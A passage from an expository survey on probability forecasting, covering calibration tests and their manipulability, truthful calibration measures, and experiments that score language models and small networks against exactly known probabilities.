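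The statistician draws a value of the unknown parameter from the prior and uses it to simulate data. The algorithm, given only the data, produces, say, 99 draws from what should be the posterior. The statistician counts how many of these draws are smaller than the original value, and repeats the process many times. If the algorithm is correct, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely, because the original value is itself a draw from the posterior given the data, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 numbers.

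An algorithm that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior also passes this check. The original value came from the prior too, so all 100 numbers come from the same distribution and the original is equally likely to take any place among them. Like the doctor who tells everyone 50%, the algorithm is right on average but has learned nothing from the data.

Modrák and colleagues show that a check of this kind can detect the problem if the quantity being ranked depends on the data as well as on the parameter. Many statisticians had believed that no such check could. Modrák and colleagues recommend ranking the likelihood, which is the probability of the data given a parameter value. The original value produced the data, so it usually fits them better than a random draw from the prior does. For example, if the parameter has a standard normal prior and the data consist of one measurement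 of it, with normal error of the same variance, the original value has a higher likelihood than a draw from the prior about 70% of the time. The figure would be 50% for a draw from the correct posterior.

In one test by Modrák and colleagues, the model had two unknown means and three observations, and the algorithm returned the prior. The ranks of the means looked fine overall because they were badly skewed in opposite directions in simulations with high and low observations, and the errors cancelled. The likelihood revealed the fault after only a handful of simulations. It was also the first quantity to show serious problems with an algorithm that got each mean right but missed the correlation between them.

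Subtler errors take more simulations to detect. When the algorithm ignored one of the three observations, checking the likelihood took about 20 simulations to reveal the error reliably. When it ignored one of 20 observations, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations. Modrák and colleagues prove that for every wrong posterior, some quantity exposes the error. One such quantity is the ratio of the correct posterior density to the computed one, but calculating it requires the correct density, which would make the check unnecessary.

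*Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) aims to go a step further and produce roughly calibrated intervals when a check of this kind finds a problem.

The original check tests the calculation, not the assumptions. The physician who believes that 20% of the screening clinic's patients have cancer would simulate patients at that rate, and 82% of the simulated patients with positive tests would have cancer. The physician's posteriors would pass the check, even though only 27% of the real patients with positive tests had cancer. Modrák and colleagues therefore tell statisticians to combine the check with others that compare the model with real data.

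### Predicting the spread of probabilities

A forecaster who can't tell which patients have a 30% risk and which have a 70% risk could still report that half the patients have each risk, rather than just "50%". *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) develops a standard for such higher-order forecasts, which are distributions over probabilities. A higher-order forecast is calibrated if, among all the cases that receive it, the values of *p\** have that distribution.

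Their example is a model that gives a 50% chance that the bone in an X-ray needs a cast. Perhaps all the X-rays that receive this forecast are ambiguous. Or perhaps half clearly show that a cast is needed and half clearly show that it isn't, but the model can't distinguish them. With one label per X-ray, the two situations look the same, because half the labels are positive in both.

Two independent labels for each X-ray would distinguish these cases. Half the pairs of labels will disagree if every X-ray is ambiguous, and none will if every X-ray is clear. The table also includes the mixture of 30% and 70%.

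| True probabilities behind a forecast of 50% | Both labels positive | Labels differ | Both labels negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every case | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 30% for half, 70% for half | 29% | 42% | 29% |
| 0% for half, 100% for half | 50% | 0% | 50% |

These figures follow from a simple fact. For a case with probability *p\**, two independent labels are both positive with probability *p\**². Averaging over cases gives the mean of *p\**², and subtracting the square of the overall rate gives the variance of *p\**:

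$$P(Y_1=1,\,Y_2=1)-P(Y=1)^2=\mathrm{Var}(p^*).$$

For the mixture, this is 0.29 − 0.25 = 0.04, the amount by which the marker improved the Brier score. Half the share of pairs that differ is the expected Brier score of a forecaster who knows *p\** for every case, which here is 0.21. So an evaluator with pairs of labels could tell the doctor who says 50% that better information would improve the score by 0.04 and that 0.21 would remain, even if the evaluator doesn't know what that information is.

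Researchers call the 0.21 aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the outcomes themselves, and the 0.04 epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the forecaster's ignorance. The division depends on *x*, so if the doctors later obtain a more informative scan, some of the uncertainty that counted as aleatoric will turn out to have come from ignorance.

Pairs of labels determine only the mean and variance of the probabilities. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that *k* labels per case determine the first *k* moments, which are the averages of *p\**, *p\**² and so on up to the *k*th power. For yes-or-no labels, their result implies that a forecaster who correctly predicts the distribution of positive shares among *k* labels misses the true distribution of *p\** by at most 1/(2√*k*) on average. This bound is 35 percentage points for pairs and 5 points for 100 labels.

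The shortfall arises because a pair can only give an estimate of 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes the probabilities look more spread out than they are. If every case has a 50% risk, a forecaster who predicts the pairs perfectly is still off by 25 points on average. Dai and colleagues know every probability in their artificial worlds, so they can measure this error by comparing the same forecasts with both the distribution of repeated labels and the distribution of true probabilities.

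Repeated labels are easy to get from a teacher model or a panel of annotators, but a patient's disease has only one outcome, and Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be used for it. They consider this limitation inherent to the task, since a forecaster who can't distinguish the cases in a group can't learn from single outcomes how risk varies within the group.

### What one outcome per case can reveal

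Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that when patients differ in what doctors know about them, no database of single outcomes is large enough to reveal *p\*(x)* without further assumptions. She considers procedures that take *n* past cases and produce an interval for the *p\*(x)* of a new one. The interval must contain the right value at least, say, 95% of the time, averaged over new cases, however *p\** depends on *x*. She also assumes that no value of *x* repeats exactly, as with detailed medical records.

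Imagine a world in which every patient has a 50% risk, and another in which a coin toss has already decided each patient's outcome, so that every risk is 0% or 100%. If no two records are the same, databases from the two worlds look alike. In the second world, each patient's *p\** equals their outcome, so a valid interval must contain the outcome 95% of the time. Because the data don't distinguish the two worlds, the procedure's interval must also contain the outcome 95% of the time in the first world, so it must usually extend to 0% or 100%.

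Barber calculates that if everyone's risk is 50%, a 95% interval must cover at least 95 percentage points on average. For the mixture of 30% and 70%, the minimum is about 92 points. The intervals can be shorter for rare events, and if everyone's risk is 1%, the minimum is 10 points. These minimums don't depend on *n*, so adding patients doesn't lower them.

Hart and his colleagues used the wrong formula, but they were therefore right that individual risks can be almost impossible to determine, though only when those risks are based on everything in a person's record. For risks based on the guide's nine categories, a larger sample gives narrower intervals, as Imrey and Dawid insist.

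Coarser information helps because values of *x* repeat. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) finds that the intervals can shrink towards zero if the number of distinct values of *x* is far below *n*², but not if it is far above. The threshold is *n*² because the result depends on how many pairs of patients match, and the number of possible pairs grows with *n*². With 1,000 patients and 10,000 equally common records, about 50 pairs will match, and each is like a pair of labels for the same case. With 100 million equally common records, probably no pairs will match.

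The other option is to make an assumption about *p\*(x)*, such as that it changes smoothly. Patients with measurements of 0.42 and 0.43 then have nearly the same risk, and an evaluator can pool them. Most statistical models assume something like this, often with good reason. But the resulting estimate of *p\*(x)* is only as reliable as the assumption, and outcomes alone can't rule out that one of these patients has a risk of 0 and the other a risk of 1.

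### Agreement without the truth

Forecasters who can't recover *p\*(x)* can still settle their disagreements. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* gives a procedure for two people who have the same data but different models. They take the cases where one model's forecasts are substantially higher than the other's. The models predict different event rates for this group, so at least one must be wrong, and the outcomes show which. They shift that model's forecasts for the group to match the observed rate, then compare the models again.

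Suppose Ann's model forecasts 30% or 70% depending on the marker, and Bob's forecasts 50% for everyone. They first look at the patients Ann puts at 70%. The observed rate in this group is 70%, so Bob raises his forecasts for them from 50% to 70%, which lowers his overall Brier score by 0.02. After the same comparison for the remaining patients, he cuts their forecasts to 30%, which lowers his score by another 0.02, and the two models now agree.

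Every correction of this kind reduces one model's squared error by at least a fixed amount, so the process can't go on for long. It ends when the models' predictions nearly match for almost everyone. The amount of data required doesn't depend on how complicated the models are.

This makes the reference class problem somewhat less serious. Two insurers who put Alice in different groups and reach different figures can reconcile them, at least if they disagree about many other customers. But the procedure guarantees only agreement. Ann and Bob would both stop at 30% and 70% even if a second marker, which neither model uses, divided the patients further.

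The final models may also disagree about a few people. If they agree for 99% of patients, each patient in the other 1% still has two forecasts, with no way to tell which to use. The paper suggests that, because these cases are so few, a panel of experts could consider each one, or the decision-maker could use whichever forecast is more favourable to the person.

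## Whether a forecaster can pass an outcome test without knowing the probabilities

Ann and Bob used past outcomes to correct their models, but a forecaster who cares only about reputation could use them to choose forecasts that will make the record look good whatever happens next. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that this always works if the test is calibration. Their forecaster announces a chance of rain every day, knows only the past weather and past forecasts, and may choose each forecast partly at random. The forecaster can follow a procedure that eventually brings the expected calibration error below any positive level chosen in advance, whatever the sequence of wet and dry days.

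The weather may depend on earlier forecasts, but not on the current day's random draw. The theorem is therefore compatible with Oakes's result, in which the weather depends on forecasts that anyone could work out beforehand. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) recalls that several journals rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true". The paper appeared seven years after the first technical report.

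### A game against the weather

In 1995, Hart found a short proof that uses a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker", who decides the weather and may want the forecaster to look bad.

1. Suppose the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may itself involve chance. The forecaster can then work out each day's probability of rain and round it to one of *N* evenly spaced values. With *N* = 10, the values are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and rounding adds at most 5 percentage points to the calibration error.
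2. Luck adds at most ½√(*N*/*T*) on average over *T* days, which is 5 points after 1,000 days. So the forecaster can keep the expected error to 10 points against any strategy they know.
3. The game has finitely many days and forecasts, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. If a player has a good enough reply to each of the opponent's strategies, that player also has a single randomised strategy that does as well against all of them. The forecaster can therefore keep the expected error to 10 points without knowing what the rainmaker will do.

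A game lasting one day shows how the third step works. Suppose the forecaster may say only 25% or 75%. Someone who knows the probability of rain can choose the nearer number and will miss the outcome (0% or 100%) by at most 50 points on average. Someone who knows nothing can meet the same limit by tossing a fair coin to choose the number, because the average error is then exactly 50 points whether or not it rains, while without the coin it could be 75.

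In general, *N*³ days are enough to guarantee an expected error of at most 1/*N*. For an error of one percentage point, that is a million days, or about 2,700 years.

The proof shows that a suitable strategy exists but doesn't construct it. Other proofs do, and Foster and Hart point to a very simple procedure called forecast-hedging. Suppose a forecaster uses multiples of 10%. So far, it has rained on three more of the 60% days than forecast, and on three fewer of the 70% days. The forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 60% and 70% for the next day.

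| Next day | Gap at 60%, if chosen | Gap at 70%, if chosen | Average change in the total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 3 becomes 3.4 | 3 becomes 2.7 | +0.05 |
| Dry | 3 becomes 2.4 | 3 becomes 3.7 | +0.05 |

The average change is the same whether or not it rains. If the total gap grows by 0.05 a day, the calibration error is 5 points, and a finer scale makes it smaller. If the two gaps are unequal, the forecaster weights the coin towards the forecast with the smaller gap. Days given 0% can't be drier than forecast and days given 100% can't be wetter, so there is always either a forecast with no gap or a neighbouring pair in which the lower forecast has been too low and the higher one too high.

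### What such a forecaster still lacks

Foster and Hart split the Brier score into two parts. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days that received it. The refinement score is the average variance of the weather among days with the same forecast. An ignorant forecaster can drive the calibration score to zero but can't control the refinement score in the same way. For example, if a pattern of recent weather leads to rain 90% of the time, a forecaster who has noticed it can give those days their own forecast, and the variance among them will be 0.09. Someone who gives them the same forecast as other days may get a variance near 0.25.

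An outsider can also calibrate a forecaster's predictions. Foster and Hart show that if the outsider replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that received the same forecast, the Brier score falls in the long run by at least the original calibration score. If it rains on 40% of the days given 70%, the reduction on those days approaches 0.09. The outsider needs the forecaster's record but no knowledge of meteorology. Foster and Hart conclude that evaluators should test experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

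Forecasts from an ignorant but calibrated forecaster still have some use. Foster and Hart prove that calibration is equivalent to a guarantee that, in the long run, nobody who acts on the forecasts could have done better by always responding to a given forecast, such as 30%, with a different action. The guarantee doesn't measure how much better a user could have done with a forecaster who understood the weather.

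### Other tests that an ignorant expert can pass

*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes how far a stricter test can solve the problem. In its setting, an expert announces a complete theory before seeing any data. The theory gives the probability of rain after every possible history of weather. The tester accepts or rejects it once the outcomes are known.

They assume that the test is fair to experts who know the truth, meaning that it accepts the correct theory with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever theory that is. A test is manipulable if an expert who knows the test in advance, but knows nothing about the probabilities, can choose a theory at random in a way that will probably pass, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

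Tests that use only the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way are called prequential, a term due to Dawid, whose own tests are all of this kind. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that every fair prequential test is manipulable if it ends after a fixed number of days. Later work extended the result to tests with no time limit, provided the test is a Borel function, a technical condition that ordinary statistical tests satisfy. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* notes that exceptions exist, but their construction relies on the axiom of choice.

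Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, extended the result to tests that can use more of the theory, as long as a decision to reject doesn't depend on what the theory predicts for later periods. A test can catch an ignorant expert only if its decision to reject uses what the theory would predict given data that nobody has seen yet. No tester can run such a test on a forecaster who announces only the next day's chance of rain.

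The 2009 paper uses a contract to show why this matters. Suppose a tester pays an expert £10 for a theory and fines the expert £100 if the test rejects it, which happens to a correct theory 5% of the time. An informed expert expects to gain £5. If the test is manipulable, an ignorant expert can expect practically the same gain whatever the weather, so both would accept the contract. If instead every way of choosing a theory at random were almost certain to fail on some sequence of weather, an ignorant expert who planned for the worst case would face a loss of about £90 and would refuse.

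Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that a correct theory passes with probability 1. Whatever strategy an ignorant forecaster uses, there are weather sequences on which it is certain to fail. The tester fixes a list of sequences, such as all those that are dry from some day onwards. For any probability threshold, the tester works out how long the actual weather would have to match each listed sequence before the theory gave the match a probability below the threshold. The test rejects the theory if, for every threshold, however small, the weather matches some listed sequence for that long.

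But those sequences may never occur. For any finite list of possible climates, an ignorant expert can still pass with probability close to 1 in all of them. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail their test, or confidently recommend using it.

### Comparing two experts

With two experts, the tester has a more practical option, which is to multiply together the probabilities each expert gave to what happened and compare the products. If one expert's forecasts are the correct probabilities, the chance that the rival's product is ever 20 times as large is at most 1 in 20, however the rival chooses forecasts. If the correct probability is always 70% and the rival always says 60%, the expert who says 70% will typically have a product 20 times as large as the rival's after about 140 events. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein developed a test of this kind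 in 2008.

The logarithm of the ratio of the products is the difference in the experts' total log losses, so this test amounts to comparing them with a proper scoring rule. Another approach extends calibration by grouping days by both experts' forecasts. On the days when one expert forecasts a 70% chance of rain and the other 50%, the frequency of rain can match at most one of them. Dawid used the same reasoning to show that forecasters who pass all his tests must come to agree.

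These comparisons identify the informed expert only if one of the two is informed and their forecasts keep differing. If both are ignorant, one may still win the product test, but that shows only that the other was worse.

### Restricting the theories or the computing power

An ignorant expert is also less able to pass if the tester limits which theories are allowed. Suppose the theory must treat the days as independent, with the same chance of rain each day, so the expert names only that chance. After 1,000 days, the tester can reject any figure more than about three percentage points from the observed frequency. An expert who picks a number evenly at random between 0 and 100% will then pass at most about 6% of the time.

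*A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs a nonmanipulable test that uses only forecasts and outcomes, for experts who must announce an exchangeable theory. In such a theory, the order of the results doesn't affect their probability. Many exchangeable theories are more complex than a fixed chance of rain. However, the tester may never be able to conclude from the data so far that the expert has failed.

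*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) finds a different restriction. In its general setting, an expert can manipulate every fair test, but a nonmanipulable test becomes possible if experts must announce opinions with the Blackwell–Dubins property. Roughly, an opinion has this property if, as evidence grows, its predictions converge with those of any opinion that rules out at least the same events. In each case, the tester has to be right that the true process belongs to the permitted class, because otherwise an honest expert isn't allowed to state it.

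A third approach relies on the limits of computation. The theorems show that a strategy for passing exists, but it may take too long to calculate. Olszewski and Sandroni cite a prequential test by Lance Fortnow and Vohra that takes a lot of computation to manipulate. It protects the tester only against experts who can't solve the hard problems built into it. Ordinary calibration tests lack this protection, because forecast-hedging takes only a few sums a day.

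### Why an informed forecaster might misreport

Calibration tests can also give the wrong incentive to a forecaster who knows the probabilities. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) considers experts who profit from their audience's decisions, such as a financial analyst who earns a commission on sales. Suppose an asset has a 70% chance of rising on half of all days and a 30% chance on the other half, and clients buy whenever the forecast is at least 60%. An honest analyst makes sales on half of all days. But the analyst could instead forecast 60% on all the 70% days and a third of the 30% days, and 30% on the rest. The asset would rise on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast in the long run, so the analyst would remain calibrated while making sales on two-thirds of all days.

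Even without a commission, a forecaster may misstate the probabilities to look calibrated. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) give a three-day example in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*. The forecaster knows that the first day is equally likely to be wet or dry, the second is certain to be dry, and the third is certain to be wet. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. A strategic one says 50% on the first day and again on whichever later day has the opposite weather, so that half of the days given 50% are wet.

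| First day | Forecaster | Forecasts | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | Honest | 50%, 0%, 100% | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Wet | Strategic | 50%, 50%, 100% | 0 | 0.167 |
| Dry | Honest | 50%, 0%, 100% | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Dry | Strategic | 50%, 0%, 50% | 0 | 0.167 |

The strategic forecaster gets an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero by forecasting 50% for an outcome that is certain, but this doubles the Brier score. If the pattern repeats for 300 days, the honest forecaster's expected ECE falls to about 0.013, while the strategic forecaster's stays at zero.

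The honest forecaster's error comes from the sampling noise that inflates ECE in small samples, and the strategic forecaster uses forecasts on later days to cancel it. Haghtalab and colleagues found large incentives to forecast strategically in all the existing calibration measures they examined, including the smooth calibration error, which avoids bins by treating similar forecasts similarly. For any independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the honest forecaster's total smooth calibration error grows like the square root of the number of events, while some other strategy keeps it to a power of the logarithm of that number.

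### Calibration measures that reward honesty

Haghtalab and colleagues call a measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities at least approximately minimises its expected value. They also want it to be complete, which roughly means that the average penalty approaches zero for correct forecasts, and sound, which roughly means that it doesn't for wrong ones. The Brier score is truthful but not complete, because someone who correctly says 50% for every fair coin toss gets a penalty of 0.25 each time, so the average never falls.

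They solve this by calculating the smooth calibration error on a random selection of days, keeping each day with probability ½, and averaging over the possible selections. In the three-day example, the honest forecaster has a gap of 0.5 if the first day is kept, so the expected gap is 0.25. The strategic forecaster has a gap of 0.5 if exactly one of the two balancing days is kept, which also gives 0.25, so the strategy no longer helps. They prove that, in general, the honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant factor times that of the best strategy.

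Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, removed even that factor for a simpler situation, in which the outcomes are independent and the forecaster states every forecast before seeing any of them. Their measure divides the forecasts into two bins at a random cut-off, adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes in each bin, squares the two totals, and averages over all cut-offs. With *T* forecasts, its expected value is

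$$\text{(squared bias of the forecasts)}+\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t(1-p_t).$$

Honest forecasts make the first term zero, and no choice of forecasts affects the second. The measure works because it doesn't divide each total by the size of its bin. Dividing would let a forecaster reduce the noise by moving cases into larger bins.

Seidenfeld's example of two independent days, with a 90% and a 10% chance of rain, shows what this achieves.

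| Forecasts | Expected ECE | Expected two-bin error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.18 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.25 |

Unlike ECE and the Brier score, the two-bin measure scores the two rows equally, so it removes the forecaster's reason to hide what they know but gives them no reason to reveal it. If the cases are a random sample, honest reporting does have a lower expected error, but the advantage shrinks as the sample grows. For 100 patients drawn at random from the mixture of 30% and 70% risks, the expected error is 0.0021 for a forecaster who reports each risk and 0.0025 for one who says 50% for everyone.

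These incentives matter even when nobody is trying to game the measure, because an engineer who keeps the model with the lowest ECE may select a distorted one. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the two-bin paper's approach to classifiers with many classes. It compares versions of an image classifier on CIFAR-100. With a standard measure of calibration error, changing the number of bins from 2,000 to 5 reversed the relationship between calibration and predictive quality, but with the paper's truthful measures the relationship stayed much the same.

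Forecasts made one day at a time are harder to handle. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no calibration measure for such forecasts can be complete, sound and exactly truthful, even if the outcomes are independent. Suppose ten fair coin tosses precede ten certain successes. If all ten tosses fail, which happens about once in a thousand times, an honest forecaster's record shows ten failures at 50% and ten successes at 100%. If the forecaster instead keeps saying 50%, the record shows ten failures and ten successes at 50%, which looks perfectly calibrated. A measure that ignores order and favours calibrated records will give the second record a better score. Gokul and colleagues extend the argument to measures that take order into account.

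The temptation to forecast dishonestly can be made extremely small, because it needs to arise only after such rare runs of luck. Gokul and colleagues construct a complete and sound measure for which the most a forecaster can gain by dishonesty shrinks almost exponentially with the number of forecasts. They subtract an allowance for sampling noise from the smooth calibration error and add a small multiple of the Brier score.

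Truthfulness is harder to achieve if the measure must also limit how much any user could regret following the forecasts. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, prove that such a measure can't be even approximately truthful if it also gives suitably small errors to someone who correctly says 50% for fair coins. The conflict arises because some users change their decision abruptly at a threshold. It largely disappears if the events are independent or if small random disturbances affect their probabilities.

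### Scoring each forecast by itself

A proper scoring rule avoids these problems when it scores each forecast separately and the forecaster wants the best expected total score. On the second of the three days in Haghtalab and colleagues' example, the forecaster knows it will be dry. Forecasting a 0% chance of rain gives the best score for that day, and no forecast made that day can change the previous day's score. This holds whether or not the events are independent.

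A contest that pays only the winner doesn't meet these conditions. If an event has a 70% chance and a rival has said 70%, also saying 70% guarantees a tie, but saying 80% wins outright 70% of the time. Paying each forecaster according to their own score restores the incentive to be honest.

None of this lets an ignorant forecaster match the Brier score of an informed one. A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, particularly if the forecaster knew how the evaluator would measure calibration. A lasting lead over a competent rival in Brier score or log loss is much stronger evidence.

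Foster and Vohra's theorem implies that a forecaster who passes the calibration test may be far from the right probability every day. The tester can't judge the forecasts against that probability instead, because the tester in these results doesn't know it, and one who did would have no need to hire an expert to state it. Using the expert's own theory as the target would give every expert a perfect score. The truthful measures don't give the evaluator a target either, because although their proofs refer to the true probabilities, the measures are calculated from forecasts and outcomes alone.

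## Experiments in which the right probability is known

Researchers who invent a world can calculate the right probability of anything in it, which nobody can look up for a real event such as rain. Dai and colleagues invented three worlds to test language models. In the first, a model reads a memo about a manuscript and forecasts whether a committee will accept it. In the second, the memo describes a company that may default on its debts. In the third, the memo describes an AI worker that may have leaked a secret letter in a file name.

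### How a memo gets an exact probability

In the third world, calculating the right probability takes only one application of Bayes' rule. A confidential project has a tag, which is one of the 26 letters of the alphabet. The worker stores each report under a name of 16 random letters. Half the time, the worker leaks the tag by putting it at a position in the name that depends on the type of report, such as the 13th letter for an error report.

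Suppose the memo reveals that the tag lies between a and h, and that the 13th letter of an error report's name is h. If the worker leaked the tag, this letter was equally likely to be any of the eight, so the probability of an h was 1/8. If the worker didn't, it was 1/26. The two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, so

$$P(\text{leak}\mid\text{memo})=\frac{1/8}{1/8+1/26}=\frac{26}{34}\approx 0.765.$$

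A letter outside the range would have ruled out a leak. Even if the memo reveals the exact tag, the probability of a leak after a match is 26/27, or 96.3%, because a random letter can match by chance.

In the peer review world, a manuscript gets a weighted score for eight qualities, such as novelty and clarity. The committee accepts it if the score plus a random adjustment reaches 11.5 and there is no serious technical flaw. The adjustment is never included in the memo, and the less informative versions also leave out novelty, or both novelty and technical validity. Dai and colleagues assigned a probability to each of 216,513 possible states of this world. To find the right probability of acceptance for a memo, they add up the probabilities of the states that fit the memo and lead to acceptance, then divide by the total for all the states that fit it. Each fact has a fixed phrase, so the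 memo's wording contains no other clues. The credit world works the same way.

### Sixteen models with 25 examples

Dai and colleagues tested eight general language models and eight "decision models", which are built to return a probability directly. Each model saw 25 memos with their outcomes, then forecast 900 new cases in each world. The score was the average KL divergence from the true probabilities. (To keep it finite, the researchers moved forecasts below 0.1% or above 99.9% to those limits.)

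GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities in the peer review world, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in the other two. Perplexity Decider, a decision model, was the cheapest in all three. In 14 cases across the three worlds, a model had no competitor that was both cheaper and more accurate. Ten of those cases involved decision models.

More examples didn't always help. The table shows how the number of examples affected two of the models in peer review. The last row is calculated from the published entropies.

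| Forecaster | KL divergence, no examples | KL divergence, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, a decision model | 0.248 | 0.203 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, a general model | 0.199 | 0.411 |
| Always states the base rate, 24.1% | 0.358 | 0.358 |

With 50 examples, Luna did worse than someone who ignored the memos and always gave the acceptance rate. Its results varied a lot between test sets, so some of this may be bad luck. In credit risk, both models improved with more examples.

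Scoring against outcomes would have ranked the models in the same order on average, but the scores would have been harder to interpret. In this version of peer review, someone who stated the true probabilities would have an expected log loss of 0.194, while Jev's would be about 0.397 with 50 examples. An evaluator who saw only the 0.397 couldn't tell that roughly half of it was avoidable.

A program can classify as accurately as possible and still give bad probabilities. A coding agent that saw 50 memos from the leak world worked out where the worker hides the tag and wrote a program that classified 500 new memos as well as possible. It was right about 97.8% of the recorded outcomes, and its expected accuracy was 98.1%. But it gave every match a probability of 100% instead of the correct 96.3%, so a single accidental match would make its log loss infinite. The agent was told to aim only for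 accuracy. Other programs got every recorded outcome right, yet their average accuracy against the true probabilities was below the best attainable.

The target in these tests is the probability that someone who knew the world's rules would give. The models have to guess those rules from examples. A reader who has never seen a leak memo can't know that the 13th letter matters, and might sensibly say 50%. If the true probability is 86.7%, that answer has a KL divergence of 0.30. The scores therefore reflect both skill at learning rules and skill at expressing uncertainty. They also depend on rules that the researchers made up, and the best model differed between worlds, so the rankings are weak evidence about which model would forecast real defaults best.

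### Checking the measuring methods

Researchers can also use known probabilities to test the usual statistical tools, such as estimates of the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier. On real data, they often estimate it by comparing each case's outcome with that of its nearest neighbour, the most similar case in the data. If both cases have a 90% probability, their outcomes will differ 18% of the time, and a formula converts this to the correct Bayes error of 10%. But if the neighbour isn't very similar, the outcomes differ more often and the estimate is too high.

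Dai and colleagues found this in peer review and credit risk. Even with 4,000 cases, the estimated range for the Bayes error often lay entirely above the true value, especially when the memos revealed all eight factors. More data narrowed the gap only slowly. With real data, researchers could conclude from such an estimate that a model was close to the best possible when it could still improve.

The experiments also tested a measure of multicalibration error, based on the largest gap between forecasts and outcomes across many groups and bins. For peer review, it covered 54 groups and ten bins. The true probabilities have an error of zero, but their measured error was positive at every sample size because the largest of hundreds of noisy gaps is almost never zero. Larger samples reduced this error, and by the same measure, always stating the base rate was still much worse than using a fitted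 model. In a third check, of higher-order calibration, forecasts that fitted a few repeated labels per case could still miss the spread of the true probabilities.

These findings should carry over to real data better than the model rankings, because sampling noise and dissimilar neighbours don't depend on the invented rules.

### Small networks and exact posteriors

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) tests whether small neural networks can learn to output exact posterior probabilities. In one task, the experimenters pair 20 input symbols with 20 output symbols at random and reveal the pairs one by one. The network has to predict the output for each new input. Once it has seen 16 pairs, four outputs are left, and the right probability for each is 25%.

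In the other main task, a hidden state changes at random and affects which symbol appears at each step. A standard recursive formula gives the posterior. The table shows the average error in bits for four types of network, measured as the difference between the entropy of the network's forecast and that of the posterior.

| Network | Random pairs | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the type behind most language models | 0.007 | 0.049 |
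| Mamba, which keeps a selective summary of the sequence | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| LSTM, an older type with a running memory | 0.009 | 0.411 |
| Plain network with no special way to handle sequences | 1.85 | 0.40 |

A different transformer, tuned for the hidden-state task, had an error of 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 steps. On sequences of 50 steps, longer than any it was trained on, the error was 0.029 bits.

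Matching entropy isn't enough to show that the probabilities are right. A network that gave 25% to each of four outputs it had already seen would have the correct entropy of 2 bits, but its probabilities would be completely wrong. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also measured KL divergence in the pairing task, and it stayed below 0.01.

The network in the pairing task was trained on the actual outputs, not on posteriors. Because log loss is a proper score, this was enough to bring the forecasts close to the right probabilities. The formula was needed only to judge the result, since a log loss of 2 bits with four outputs left doesn't by itself show that no forecaster could do better.

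Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) later found limits to this success in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, which added uncertainty about the type of rule. Half the time, the rule shifts each of 16 numbers by the same amount, wrapping around at the end. Otherwise, it pairs them at random. The first pair reveals nothing about the type of rule. A second pair with the same shift is certain under the first type and has a probability of 1/15 under the second, so the posterior probability of a shift rule rises to 15/16, or 93.8%. A third such pair raises it to 99.5%.

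A small transformer learned this fairly well when the symbols were ordinary numbers, with an error of 0.12 bits. When the experimenters renamed the numbers in every sequence and listed their order at the start, the error was 1.28 bits. Renaming doesn't change the posterior, so it wouldn't have affected a reasoner that fully understood the problem. A network 112 times larger still failed. But the error was about 0.01 bits, even with changing names, for a rule that requires no arithmetic because applying it twice returns every symbol to itself.

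Dalal and colleagues also tested leading commercial language models. The models' forecasts moved in the right direction, but their error was roughly 55 times that of the small network trained for the task. The researchers call this figure only a rough guide because they had limited access to the models' probabilities. An exact match on one artificial task doesn't guarantee a match on another, let alone in medical diagnosis.

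### What the order of examples costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, tested ordinary pretrained models from the Qwen2.5 family. The simplest task was to continue a random sequence of 0s and 1s. With a standard prior, the Bayesian probability of another 1 after *s* ones in *n* symbols is

$$\frac{s+\tfrac12}{n+1}.$$

After three 1s and a 0, this gives 70%, regardless of their order. The models' forecasts did depend on the order, so they can't have been exact Bayesian predictions. Chlon and colleagues asked how much this dependence affects log loss.

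Suppose the right probability is 70%, and a model forecasts 60% for one order and 80% for another. The KL divergences are 0.022 and 0.028, which average 0.025. The average of the two forecasts is exactly 70%, which has a divergence of zero, so the whole 0.025 comes from using one arbitrary order. Chlon and colleagues prove that the expected divergence for a single order always equals the divergence of the averaged forecast plus a nonnegative amount that comes from using only one order.

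With sequences of 256 symbols, the divergence for a single order was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model. Averaging over orders gave about 0.002 and 0.001 bits, but the averaged figures are for KL divergence in the opposite direction.

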